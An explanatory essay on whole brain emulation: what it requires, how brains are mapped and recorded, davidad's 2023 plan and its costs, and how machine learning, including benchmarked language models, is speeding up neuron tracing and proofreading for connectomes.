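# Using AI tools to bring about brain emulation before general AI

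## What brain emulation requires and why some want it before general AI

Brain emulation means building a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces its parts and how they affect one another over time, closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has done this for a human or a mouse, and even the best models of worms and flies fall short. Most neuroscientists working toward it want a digital brain on which they could test theories of memory or treatments for disease. Some people worried about advanced AI instead want software copies of human minds to exist before general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can and isn't copied from a brain. General AI looks likely to come first, so some of them propose using today's machine learning to speed up emulation.

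Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to a 2007 workshop in Oxford. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap that followed, describes the basic procedure as scanning the structure of one brain in detail, turning the scan into software, and running the software on suitable hardware. Its boldest hypothesis is that a complete inventory of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, would be enough to do this without understanding how the brain as a whole produces thought. The AI proposal depends heavily on this hypothesis, because AI tools can plausibly speed up the inventory, but it is much less clear that they can produce a theory of the mind.

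### Emulation, simulation and brain-inspired AI

A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the inner causes. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap defines the distinction formally. A brain's state x(t) changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I stands for the inputs. A model with its own state X(t) and rule F simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. No model of a brain could strictly meet this standard, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and tiny starting errors then grow without limit. The roadmap therefore also offers a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so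 that the model does something the original brain might have done.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the first comprehensive survey of the field since the roadmap, illustrates this distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the diarist's style and opinions but still invent an answer when asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out. An emulation would either have the memory or be able to report that it didn't.

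Many of the "digital twins" now in the news are simulations in this sense. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* described models of 6,986 people, each with 90 connected brain regions. Researchers adjusted each model until its output resembled that person's brain scans. But a region contains many millions of neurons, and different underlying processes can produce the same scan. Stanford's plan for a human brain twin, described in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), also relies on training a model, using five years' worth of data. Training a model to match recordings does not by itself make its inner workings match the brain's.

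Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes among AI built from the ground up, "neuromorphic" AI that borrows general principles from the brain, and emulation of one particular human brain. Bostrom has argued that the neuromorphic route is the least safe of these. Neuromorphic AI could copy some of the brain's mechanisms without copying any person's values, so some people who would welcome brain emulation worry that an unfinished emulation programme could lead to neuromorphic AI instead.

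### The parts that a model must include

A neuron is a cell that collects signals through branching fibres and, when enough arrive, sends a brief electrical pulse called a spike along its outgoing fibre. Ion channels, proteins that form pores in the cell's outer membrane, produce the spike by letting charged atoms through. A neuron's mix of channels affects how readily it fires. At a synapse, the outgoing fibre meets another cell across a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses the gap and binds to receptors, proteins on the receiving cell that excite or inhibit it. The number and type of receptors help set the strength of the synapse. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, act more slowly and broadly.

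Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail at which a model could represent the brain, from broad mental functions down to quantum physics. Level 4 includes spiking neurons, level 5 adds ion channels, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. In an informal poll, most of the experts at the workshop guessed that emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. No one has since established whether they were right. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no level below which finer detail stops mattering.

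### Recording, mapping and modelling

Zanichelli and colleagues divided the work into three capabilities: recording the activity of living brains, mapping their wiring, and building computational models from both. The 2008 roadmap had listed scanning, interpreting the scan and simulating. Recording from living brains has become a higher priority because a wiring map leaves out too much information. For example, even if it shows a dozen synapses between two neurons, it doesn't show how strongly one drives the other.

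Researchers record neural activity either by inserting electrodes, which detect individual spikes from hundreds or thousands of cells, or by making neurons glow when active and filming them. Filming covers more cells but is usually too slow to separate spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues found no experiment that had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Most recordings last minutes or hours, often with the animal's head clamped in place.

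Mapping produces a connectome, a map of every neuron in a brain or brain region and the synapses between them. Two kinds of microscopy can supply the images needed to make one.

Electron microscopy uses beams of electrons, which resolve far finer detail than light. Technicians preserve the dead brain with chemicals, embed it in resin, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice. Software then performs segmentation, which assigns points in the three-dimensional image to individual neurons. People proofread the result, a slow job of finding where the software has fused two neurons or split one. The images show the shapes of neurons in excellent detail but reveal little about their chemistry, since different receptors look alike. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that imaging a human brain would take about 190,000 scope-years,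 a scope-year being one microscope running continuously for one year.

Expansion microscopy enlarges preserved tissue so that a light microscope can resolve finer detail. Researchers infuse the tissue with a gel, loosen the tissue chemically and add water, and the gel swells 16 to 24 times in each direction, carrying the molecules with it. An ordinary light microscope blurs together anything closer than roughly 400 nanometres, but after twentyfold swelling it can separate points that began 20 nanometres apart. Emulation researchers like the method mainly because fluorescent antibodies can also mark particular receptors, four to six kinds per pass and up to about twenty with repeated staining. The memo estimates that imaging a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years with the best demonstrated set-up, or about 16,000 if someone combines that set-up's tissue preparation with faster existing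 microscopes, which nobody has yet done at the necessary resolution. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons 2025), a lay companion by the project lead of the 2025 report, estimates that the swollen brain would occupy about 18 cubic metres.

Both methods destroy the tissue they image. Preservation halts every living process, and researchers then slice the tissue or embed it in gel. Gentler methods don't capture enough detail or reach deep enough, because living tissue scatters light. The best microscopes for intact brains resolve about a thousandth of a millimetre, and only to a depth of about one millimetre. If a team learns after a scan that it should have stained for one more protein, it cannot stain and scan the same brain again.

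Modelling has come further than one might expect. A modern laptop can run a simple model of an insect's brain. A team at Fudan University in China used 14,012 graphics processors to run a model with 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has. It ran about 120 times slower than real time. But the team had to guide the wiring with a brain scan that cannot show single neurons, so the model did not reproduce any person's actual connections. Schons reports only moderate correlations between the model's predicted scans and real ones.

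That experiment fits the main finding of the 2025 survey. Its short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), identifies more and better experimental data as the chief need, ahead of hardware or algorithms. Memory and the links between processors do limit emulation at mammalian scale, but researchers could not learn how a given neuron behaves from faster chips alone. Schons, Zanichelli and colleagues collected figures that show how quickly the data become scarcer for larger brains.

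| Animal | Neurons | Largest share recorded at once | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | about 50% | complete for about ten individuals |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | about 80% | whole brain imaged, proofreading under way |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 1% | complete |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1–2% | about 1 mm³ of roughly 500 |
| Human | about 86 billion | close to 0% | about 1 mm³ of more than a million |

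Even a complete map of a brain's connections leaves out a good deal. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), compared the fly's connectome to a wiring diagram that shows which wire goes where, but not how strong the signal is at each contact, how learning changes that strength, or what a dose of a neuromodulator would do. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and no more than about 5,000 when neighbouring fields are included.

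### Frozen emulations and emulations that learn

Microscopy gives a single snapshot of a dead brain, so it cannot show how a synapse changes. This is a serious gap because a living brain alters its connections as it works. Some synapses strengthen or weaken within seconds, others over minutes or hours, and new ones form over days and weeks. The rules by which neurons and synapses change with activity over minutes to days are called update rules, and researchers have only rough descriptions of most of them from laboratory preparations.

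A model that leaves them out is a frozen emulation. Its synapses stay fixed, so it can process information but cannot learn or form lasting memories. The memo's guess is that such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Popular accounts tend to describe more capable emulations. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026), for example, described a twin that would keep the original's ability to learn and adapt.

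Whether a frozen model counts as an emulation depends on the definition. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) sets a minimum standard of nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, varied cell types and activity at the speed of spikes, but does not require learning. Sandberg and Bostrom required the full human range of learning before a model could count as emulating even a generic human brain, and most of the original's memories and skills before it could count as emulating an individual. The stricter standard is the relevant one for anyone who wants emulated researchers, because research takes months and depends on remembering earlier work.

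Getting the update rules slightly wrong might be worse than leaving them out. The memo notes that antidepressants, sleep loss and small genetic differences all alter learning or temperament, and suggests that a flawed emulation could resemble a person on a long course of some drug. The analogy is loose because sedatives such as benzodiazepines, another of the memo's examples, also act directly on receptors within minutes, so their effect on memory is weak evidence about learning rules in particular. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an emulation will either work or fail outright.

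### The case for emulation first

That assumption matters because the case for building emulations first is mostly about motives. Engineers do not know how to guarantee that a general AI will have the goals they intended. A faithful copy of a human mind would have human motives, since whatever produces them in the brain would also be in the model, and its makers could choose whom to copy. They could then run many copies of a trusted researcher, perhaps faster than real time, to work on AI safety. A more ambitious plan is for the copies to raise their own intelligence and so stay ahead of engineered AI. AI researchers could also do something more modest and study a single emulation as an example of human values.

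Each step is open to doubt. The memo estimates that emulations could run at up to about five times human speed on current hardware, which would help but is far below the hundredfold speedup needed to fit a century of thought into a year. It also questions whether a decent person would stay decent after becoming software, in circumstances no human has faced.

The usual objection is that emulation will come too late to be much use as a safety plan. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, described human emulation as likely a few decades away, while the memo's author expects general AI probably within five to ten years.

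Another objection is that attempting brain emulation could do harm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but argues that a project that solves only part of the problem would mostly teach engineers to build better AI. The memo suggests this risk is small at present budgets. It estimates roughly, with an AI model's help, that spending $100 million on emulation would bring general AI forward by about a day. That estimate is for modest spending, so it does not settle how much harm a crash programme could do.

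### Closing the gap with pre-transformative AI

Some advocates accept that emulation is progressing too slowly and propose to speed it up with pre-transformative AI. This is AI that is useful for research but has not yet changed the economy or the pace of science on the scale of the industrial revolution. The researcher known as davidad presented a full plan for human emulation at a 2023 workshop, and Sandberg joined the debate over it in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. Machine learning has already cut key error rates in neuron tracing by a factor of ten or more, as Zanichelli and colleagues report, and mapping costs per neuron have fallen steeply.

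If data are the bottleneck, however, a better algorithm helps only if it makes data cheaper to collect or extracts more from existing data. Preserving, swelling and staining a block of tissue takes days regardless of the software used. The proposal also depends on a narrow range of AI capability, strong enough to bring emulation forward by decades but short of the general AI that emulation is meant to precede.

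As of late 2026, it is debatable where that space ends, partly because the definition refers to effects while much of the argument about AI concerns abilities. Judged by abilities, the boundary could be close. Schons wrote in October 2025 that language models had already surpassed humans in many cognitive tasks. The effects vary by field. Neuron tracing has changed enormously, but whole-brain recording in mammals has not. Economic effects take even longer to appear, so people may not agree on when AI crossed the line until some years after it did.

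The label "pre-transformative" also covers very different systems. A neuron-tracing network is narrow AI, meaning it is trained for one task and can't pursue goals outside it. An AI that plans and runs its own experiments might count as pre-transformative too, but it would be much harder to call safe.

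## Davidad's 2023 plan for human emulation before 2040

Davidad is the online name of David Dalrymple, a computer scientist who had led an international project on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. In May 2023 he gave a ten-minute talk, *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines*, to a workshop of about thirty researchers in Oxfordshire. He described his plan as the first concrete one he had seen that might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding. That November he defended it in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a written discussion with Sandberg and with Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety.

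The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes ambitious technologies, held a workshop on whole brain emulation in 2023 because many people had come to expect general AI sooner. The organisers wrote in *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) that hurrying emulation makes sense only if general AI isn't imminent, a concerted effort can speed emulation up considerably, and the hurry creates no serious new risks. Davidad mostly tried to show that the speed-up is possible, at a price.

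### From living organoids to a preserved brain

Nobody can learn how a human brain's structure produces its activity by comparing the two in one person, because scanning destroys the brain and no instrument can record most of its neurons first. Davidad proposed learning this from organoids, small clumps of brain tissue that biologists grow from human cells.

Biologists would grow organoids thin enough to see through and film every neuron in them as it fires. Technicians would then preserve, slice, expand and scan each organoid to map its parts, using antibodies to mark its receptors. A machine-learning team would use many pairs of films and maps to train a model that turns a map into a set of differential equations. The team could run these equations to predict the tissue's activity and check the prediction against the film. It would also check the model against slices of human brain tissue.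 The project would scan a whole human brain only after these checks, using automatic slicing machines and a vast number of microscopes, and would then apply the trained model to the scan.

Dalrymple had ruled out relying on neural dust, tiny implants that would report activity from inside the living brain by ultrasound. He also rejected electron microscopy with membrane stains, which would not show receptors.

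An organoid has no behaviour to check, however, so it could show whether a scan predicts activity but not whether it captures a memory. A team that emulated a worm could at least test whether the emulation preserved the worm's memory of where to find food. Matching an organoid's rhythms wouldn't prove much, because almost any network of neurons with feedback will oscillate. Thiergart also worried that a small piece of tissue may lack inputs that only a whole brain provides.

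The organiser of the discussion, who writes as jacobjacob, asked whether someone could skip scanning and train a very large AI model to predict neural activity. Thiergart and davidad both feared that such a model would match the recordings but behave unpredictably in new situations. Davidad argued that a scan is safer because it captures the physical causes of the activity, so one can deduce what the brain will do instead of extrapolating from past examples. This is only partly true of his own plan, because the step from structure to equations is itself learned from examples, and a model trained on organoids could go wrong when applied to an adult brain with decades of experience.

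### Why the scan must show membrane proteins

Davidad uses the speed of human reactions to work out what a scan must capture. People react in a fraction of a second, and each neuron involved must respond even faster. In that time chemicals can diffuse across the tiny gap at a synapse but not much further, so any other signal involved must be electrical. Electrical signals depend on voltage differences, which in brain tissue exist only across cell membranes. The processing behind quick thought must therefore happen in membranes and synapses. On this view, a scan can ignore gene regulation, chemical marks on DNA and the cell's internal scaffolding.

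Davidad thinks many people are wrong to conclude that a map of shapes and connections is enough, because membranes contain different mixes of receptors, ion channels and other proteins. He guessed that at least dozens of kinds of these proteins differ enough to matter, so a scan would have to measure the density of each kind all over each neuron. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that the human brain may have only a few hundred types of neuron, each recognisable by its shape and behaving much the same at every synapse. Davidad doubted this because he thinks the brain stores much of its memory in the relative numbers of receptors at different synapses.

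Davidad thought the plan was most likely to fail at telling so many proteins apart. One option is to stain the tissue repeatedly, but this can currently distinguish only about twenty labels, fewer than the dozens he wanted, and each round adds imaging time and wears down the tissue. Another is to join several dye molecules into one tag with its own combination of colours, so that a single round of staining could show many proteins. Davidad said that chemistry was his weak point and that he didn't know whether this would work.

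The extra detail also takes more computing power to simulate. One commenter on the discussion used the 2008 roadmap's figures and a guess at the world's total computing capacity to calculate that this capacity could run just under 10,000 emulations made of simple spiking neurons, but at most one at the next level of detail, which includes ion channels. The 2026 memo is far more optimistic about hardware, so this calculation is at best a warning that membrane proteins may take a lot of resources to simulate as well as to scan.

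Other speakers at the workshop questioned the claim that everything outside the synapse must be electrical. Barry Bentley reported that in *C. elegans* only about 1% of the neuron pairs with correlated activity have a synapse between them, and he suspected that chemicals released outside synapses explain much of the rest. But two neurons can also fire together because a third drives both, which weakens this evidence. Renaud Jolivet complained that his colleagues had ignored glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. When Thiergart raised glia later, davidad gave about a 30% chance that they would prove a blocker, compared with about 70% for membrane proteins. He added that glia probably do their computing with membrane proteins too, and that the scan would include them anyway.

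His answer about slow thought was much weaker. A commenter, Tsvi, said that most of the thinking people care about takes more than five minutes, not three seconds, and may depend on changes that aren't electrical. Another commenter noted that the worm *C. elegans* learns a preferred temperature over several hours by making new proteins and adjusting the signalling inside a neuron. Some of what the worm has learned may therefore be stored in the chemistry that davidad argued a scan could leave out.

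To test how much this matters, jacobjacob imagined a mathematics olympiad champion, scanned on the way into the exam and emulated with fixed synapses. He suspected the emulation would do about as well as the champion. A commenter replied that the champion had done the real learning in the months of practice beforehand, and that an emulated physicist who couldn't build new knowledge on old wouldn't write groundbreaking papers.

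Davidad conceded that an emulation made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories, and said he had often told people so. He thought the usefulness of such a frozen emulation for safety research would depend on whether people can break hard problems into pieces small enough for someone with no lasting memory to solve, and he was very unsure about that. His original argument from reaction times therefore supports a much more limited product than the emulated researchers that make the plan attractive.

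### Which stages AI could speed up first

Davidad ranked the stages of the work by how soon AI could accelerate them. Computer vision came first, since deep learning had begun to transform the processing of brain images by 2017. Second was modelling a nervous system's dynamics from its map. He considered this not far off, though it needs more mathematical structure than ordinary deep learning. Third was computational microscopy, in which software steers the beams and lenses toward the most informative measurements, so the microscope needs fewer electrons or photons. Engineering the microscopes and sample-preparation machines would be harder to automate, because it combines optics, electronics and mechanics. He put manufacturing last, including planning production, cutting costs and replacing broken parts. Automating all of that would take something close to a superhuman AI that could maintain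 a fleet of robots without people.

Unfortunately, most of his budget goes to building microscopes, which is at the bottom of this list. Better computer vision doesn't reduce the number of microscopes needed, though computational microscopy could. With pre-transformative AI, people would still have to build and repair most of the equipment, and the participants discussed needing 100,000 technicians.

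Sandberg was more worried about finding out why an emulation is wrong. Suppose a team records some tissue, scans it, runs the simulation and gets activity that doesn't match. The cause could be a bug in the simulator, a bad scan or a faulty recording, and AI assistants could check for all of these in parallel. But if they find no fault, the model must be missing something about the brain, and someone has to work out what it is and how to scan for it. Sandberg thought this needed human-level intelligence or better. He feared that without it a team would keep adjusting parameters until a wrong model fitted the data very well, and would have no idea what to study next.

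Jacobjacob replied that automation could still help a lot if researchers only have to ask what is missing a few times a week, because speeding up everything else might let them ask it several times a day. That works if the checks take most of the time. If testing each new idea requires growing another batch of organoids or developing a new stain, that lab work will still limit how many ideas they can try.

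Sandberg's neural pretty-printer would at least let a team practise on a problem with a known answer. Researchers would take an artificial neural network that performs a known computation and convert it into Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, whose equations describe how currents through ion channels produce spikes. They would fold these neurons into a realistic three-dimensional tangle and simulate the images a given microscope would take of it. A second team, or an AI, would then try to reconstruct the original computation from the images. If the reconstruction failed, the scanning method or the analysis would be at fault.

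A workshop group estimated that the idea would cost $750,000 over six months. It expected trouble fitting the artificial neurons together without overlaps, and proposed to judge success by giving the original and the reconstruction the same inputs and comparing their outputs. Another group suggested a simpler exercise, deleting information from an artificial network and seeing how much of its function machine learning could restore. Such tests could save a lot of laboratory time, but Sandberg acknowledged that they can't reveal a mechanism nobody has thought of, because people build the artificial tissue from what they already know about brains.

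### 600,000 microscopes or 300 X-ray beamlines

Davidad estimated the cost of scanning during the discussion. The human central nervous system occupies about 1,400 cubic centimetres. He assumed that the tissue would expand 11-fold in each dimension, which multiplies its volume by 11³, or 1,331, to about 1.9 cubic metres. He considered imaging it with light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate and photograph one thin plane of tissue at a time, or with X-rays from a synchrotron. A synchrotron is a particle accelerator that supplies intense beams to several experimental stations called beamlines.

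| | Light-sheet microscopes | X-ray beamlines |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one machine | 10,000 cubic micrometres a second | 1 cubic millimetre a minute, after a hoped-for tenfold improvement |
| Machine-years for one brain | about 6 million | about 3,000 |
| Machines for a ten-year scan | about 600,000 | about 300 |
| Price of each machine | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Total | about $120 billion | about $3 billion |

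The $120 billion doesn't include research or running costs, and jacobjacob quoted about $500 billion over 15 years for the whole project. One participant noted that mass production might make the microscopes much cheaper. Going from one microscope to roughly 600,000 takes about 19 doublings of total production. If each doubling cut the price by a fifth, the last microscopes would cost about 1.4% as much as the first. But companies already make light-sheet microscopes, so some of those doublings have happened.

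A synchrotron X-ray beam has a single wavelength and forms its image from what passes through the tissue, so it can distinguish very few labels. Davidad's $3 billion figure for the X-ray route therefore assumes that software can predict receptor densities from the size of each synapse and the type of each cell. To learn that relationship, a team would first have to measure receptors directly in samples from every brain area, so it would still face the labelling problem, but on much less tissue.

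Newer figures make light microscopy look much better. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) lists light-sheet microscopes 30 to 140 times faster than davidad assumed. The fastest images a cubic millimetre in 9.4 minutes and costs about $104,000. Davidad gave ten minutes for an existing X-ray beamline, which costs about a hundred times as much. The microscope's images are coarser, so the tissue would need to be expanded 24 times in each dimension, and one microscope would then take 373,000 years to image a human brain. Scanning a brain in ten years would require about 37,000 microscopes, at a cost of about $4 billion.

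This is a best case, because nobody has combined that microscope with 24-fold expansion. Collins and colleagues also note that there is no proven way to cut a brain for expansion without losing tissue at the cuts. Each extra round of staining would add to the imaging time. Storing the raw images of one human brain would cost about $2.3 billion at 2023 prices, which davidad's calculation leaves out.

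Meanwhile, the cost of the X-ray imaging has probably gone up. Collins (2026), in *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy*, puts the speed of current beamlines at up to half a cubic millimetre a minute, already half of what davidad hoped for. But with elevenfold expansion, each point in an X-ray image would represent about 27 nanometres of the original tissue, and Collins thinks tracing neurons requires 10 to 20 nanometres if the resolution is the same in every direction. Twentyfold expansion would achieve that, but there would be six times as much gel to image. At today's speed and davidad's price per beamline, a ten-year scan would then cost more than $40 billion.

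Collins had been much more optimistic in 2023. Lifeboat Foundation's *Feasibility of mapping the human brain with expansion x-ray microscopy* includes his announcement that X-rays might image a human brain in about a year for roughly $10 million. His workshop talk had assumed only fourfold expansion, which davidad considered too coarse to measure synapses. Davidad thought this explained about a factor of ten of the difference between their estimates, and guessed that Collins had counted on several synchrotron improvements all working together.

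### Funding and experiments since the workshop

When jacobjacob asked what he would start in his first week with $1 billion, davidad gave what amounts to a checklist for the plan. He would fund both approaches to labelling membrane proteins, a beamline just for brains, and organoids with a wide variety of human neurons. He would buy a handful of light-sheet microscopes and recruit a machine-learning team to turn scans into equations. He also wanted robotic assembly lines for microscopes and a finished emulation of *C. elegans*, which one commenter thought should come before attempting a larger brain.

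The workshop's grants were tiny by comparison. Participants voted to give $3,000 to a survey of scanning methods, $2,000 to a design for emulating the simplest set of neurons that holds a testable memory, and $1,000 to a study of brain-computer interfaces for AI safety. The neural pretty-printer came fourth. Collins, Huffman and Koene had all attended, and their comparison of microscopes covered much of what the proposed survey was meant to cover. Foresight Institute later launched a grants programme for this kind of work and brought 60 experts to a second workshop in Berkeley in May 2024.

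A $20,000 grant from Foresight paid for the first test of X-ray imaging on expanded tissue, which Collins reported in January 2026. A contractor expanded a piece of mouse cortex 18-fold and coated it with gold, because expanded tissue is mostly water and barely shows up in X-rays. The gold treatment shrank the tissue back to about eightfold. An ordinary laboratory X-ray machine showed the neurons' cell bodies (their rounded centres) as dark spots, but none of their branches were visible because the gold had also stuck to much of the surrounding material. The gold had penetrated only a few hundred micrometres. The result is encouraging for $20,000, but it is still very far from tracing a neuron. A synchrotron would be much faster, but its beam would destroy the gel unless the sample were frozen, and nobody has shown that freezing is enough.

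X-ray work on unexpanded tissue has gone further. *On the cusp of x-ray tomographic mapping of the human brain* (2024) describes work at a Hamburg synchrotron showing that it is feasible to image a whole human brain at single-cell resolution, though cells are hundreds of times larger than the gap at a synapse. The Lifeboat Foundation reported that a team led by the Francis Crick Institute in London has captured the connections between mouse neurons with X-rays by embedding the tissue in radiation-resistant material from the aerospace industry. Collins notes that techniques with this resolution are still fairly slow and have worked only on samples less than a millimetre across.

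The best-developed work on labelling comes from E11 Bio, a non-profit set up in California in 2021. E11 Bio's *E11bio PRISM* describes using viruses to give neurons in a mouse's hippocampus different combinations of protein tags, then expanding the tissue and staining it repeatedly to read the tags. The repeated staining is close to what davidad wanted, but the tags identify neurons to make them easier to trace, and don't identify the receptors on them. The method also requires infecting living cells, so technicians couldn't use it on a human brain donated after death. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* lists adding molecular information, such as synapse markers, as a further aim. Convergent Research's February 2026 job notice, *Scientist, Light Sheet Microscopy*, describes the group as still working toward a whole mouse brain.

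By the time of the 2023 discussion, Davidad had already moved on to a different plan at ARIA, a British government research funder. He wrote that he was no longer pursuing emulation partly because he thought even an emulation that could learn wouldn't save the world from dangerous AI.

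## Tracing neurons by machine and the cost of a mouse connectome

Davidad ranked computer vision as the stage of emulation research that AI could speed up first, and AI has already sped up one part of it, neuron tracing. The mouse brain is a good case for judging how much money this saves, because researchers have estimated the cost of mapping all of it with and without the latest tools. In 2023 Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, expected a mouse connectome to cost billions of dollars, nearly all of it to pay people to correct the software's mistakes. In 2026 Schons thought $100 million might be enough.

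### How software traces a neuron

Segmentation software works on a stack of electron microscope images, which form a three-dimensional grid of grey points called voxels. In 2018 Michał Januszewski and colleagues at Google published an influential segmentation method, the flood-filling network, which traces one neuron at a time.

The software starts from a single voxel inside a neuron. The network receives a small box of the image around that voxel and a record of the voxels already assigned to the neuron. It then estimates the probability that each voxel in the box belongs to the same neuron. Where the high-probability region reaches the side of the box, the software shifts the box in that direction and runs the network again. The traced region spreads along the neuron's branches until no voxel at its edge is likely enough to add. The software then picks a new starting point in unassigned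 tissue. The network learns to make these estimates from blocks of tissue that people have traced by hand.

Another common method estimates whether each pair of neighbouring voxels belongs to the same neuron, and then groups the voxels accordingly. Both methods fail where the membranes that separate neurons are hard to see. Axons, the outgoing fibres, can be less than 100 nanometres thick, so one damaged or missing slice can make an axon seem to end. The software then stops too early and splits one neuron into two. A membrane imaged at a shallow angle appears as a grey smear instead of a sharp line, and the software can trace through it and merge two neurons. Requiring stronger evidence before the software adds a voxel reduces merges but causes more splits.

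Researchers often score a segmentation by its expected run length, roughly how far one can follow a neuron before reaching an error. Google Research's *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* separately tracks the rate of merges, where two neurons are wrongly joined, because people can correct the remaining errors efficiently only if merges are very rare. A single merge can assign thousands of a neuron's synapses to its neighbour.

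Machine-traced neurons need many corrections. The FlyWire project made about three million edits to map a female fruit fly's brain, according to *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That is around 21 for each of the fly's 140,000 neurons. Mouse neurons are far larger and have more branches. A project on mouse cortex needed more than a million manual fixes to trace about 1,500 neurons thoroughly, or almost 700 per neuron, according to *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025).

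### PATHFINDER and the remaining human work

When proofreaders can't tell from the nearby image whether two pieces belong together, they zoom out and check whether the joined pieces would look like a neuron. PATHFINDER, which Google released in 2025, automates much of this. It segments the image into fragments, finds the ways they could fit together, and scores how plausible each resulting shape is. Checking the whole shape can catch errors that a close-up would miss, since a false merge often produces a shape that real neurons don't have, such as two axons joined in an X.

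PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method when its developers tested it on all the axons in a block of mouse cortex. They estimated that this would let people proofread up to 84 times as much tissue in the same time when mapping a whole mouse brain.

Schons puts the resulting speed at 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. His essay for Asimov Press, *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes this as the tool's own proofreading speed, but Google's other figures suggest it is the speed of a person proofreading with the tool's help. At that rate, proofreading a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take one person about 7.4 million hours, or roughly 3,700 years of full-time work.

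A figure in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) implies almost the same total. The researchers trained a generative model called MoGen on 1,795 human-checked mouse axons to produce millions of artificial neuron shapes. Human experts couldn't tell fragments of these from real ones. When the artificial shapes made up 10% of PATHFINDER's training data, its errors fell by 4.4%, mostly because it made fewer merge errors. They calculate that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If 4.4% of the proofreading is 157 person-years, the total is about 3,600 person-years.

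That is a huge improvement, but its size depends on the baseline. Wellcome's *scaling connectomics* estimated that proofreading a mouse brain might take about 100,000 person-years. By that estimate, PATHFINDER would cut the labour about 28-fold. The 84-fold figure assumes that a person working without PATHFINDER proofreads only 800 cubic micrometres an hour, or more than 300,000 person-years for the whole brain. Both comparisons also extrapolate from one block of cortex to a brain with many other kinds of tissue, and assume that few slices are lost or damaged.

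### Language models as proofreaders

General-purpose AI models might take over some of the remaining work, since many proofreading decisions are yes-or-no questions about a few images. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected more than 716,000 decisions by expert proofreaders of mouse, fly, zebrafish and human tissue, and trained a single image-recognition network on them. The paper's summary on Hugging Face claims that the network has human-level accuracy and is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence is a good guide to how often it is right. If so, a project could accept the confident answers and send people only the doubtful ones.

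Li and colleagues used the same collection to test models that take both images and text. They gave each model images of a location from several angles, with the relevant segments coloured in. The task was to determine whether two segments belonged to the same neuron or whether one segment was a single neuron. Without any examples, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two of the leading commercial models of mid-2026, scored between 57% and 73% on mouse and fly tissue, compared with 50% for guessing. Four worked examples raised the best score to 76%.

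Specific training made much more difference than general ability. Li and colleagues adapted three much smaller open models using the collection's training data, and the best scores were 95% on possible splits and 91% on possible merges. These were about the same as the scores of Brown and colleagues' purpose-built network, which costs less to run. Li and colleagues also trained models only on mouse and fly tissue and tested them on human tissue. There, the best language model identified merge errors with 77% accuracy, compared with 67% for the best conventional network, but a conventional network was slightly ahead on possible splits.

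Models with these scores are still some way from replacing human proofreaders. They were tested at places where proofreaders had made an edit and at matched places where they hadn't, so they didn't have to search a brain for errors. A system that made three million decisions at 91–95% accuracy would get 150,000 to 270,000 wrong. The models also answered one question at a time. An agent that followed a neuron through the tissue, decided where to look and repaired the errors it found would have a harder job, and one bad merge could lead it into the wrong neuron.

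### The labour behind a finished fly map

In September 2026 Google and Janelia, a research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in Virginia, published a map of the male fruit fly's whole central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. Google's software did the initial tracing, and Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, automated part of the proofreading. People still checked the tracing, repaired the errors and annotated the neurons, and Januszewski and Rieger describe the map as the product of years of work by both computers and human experts.

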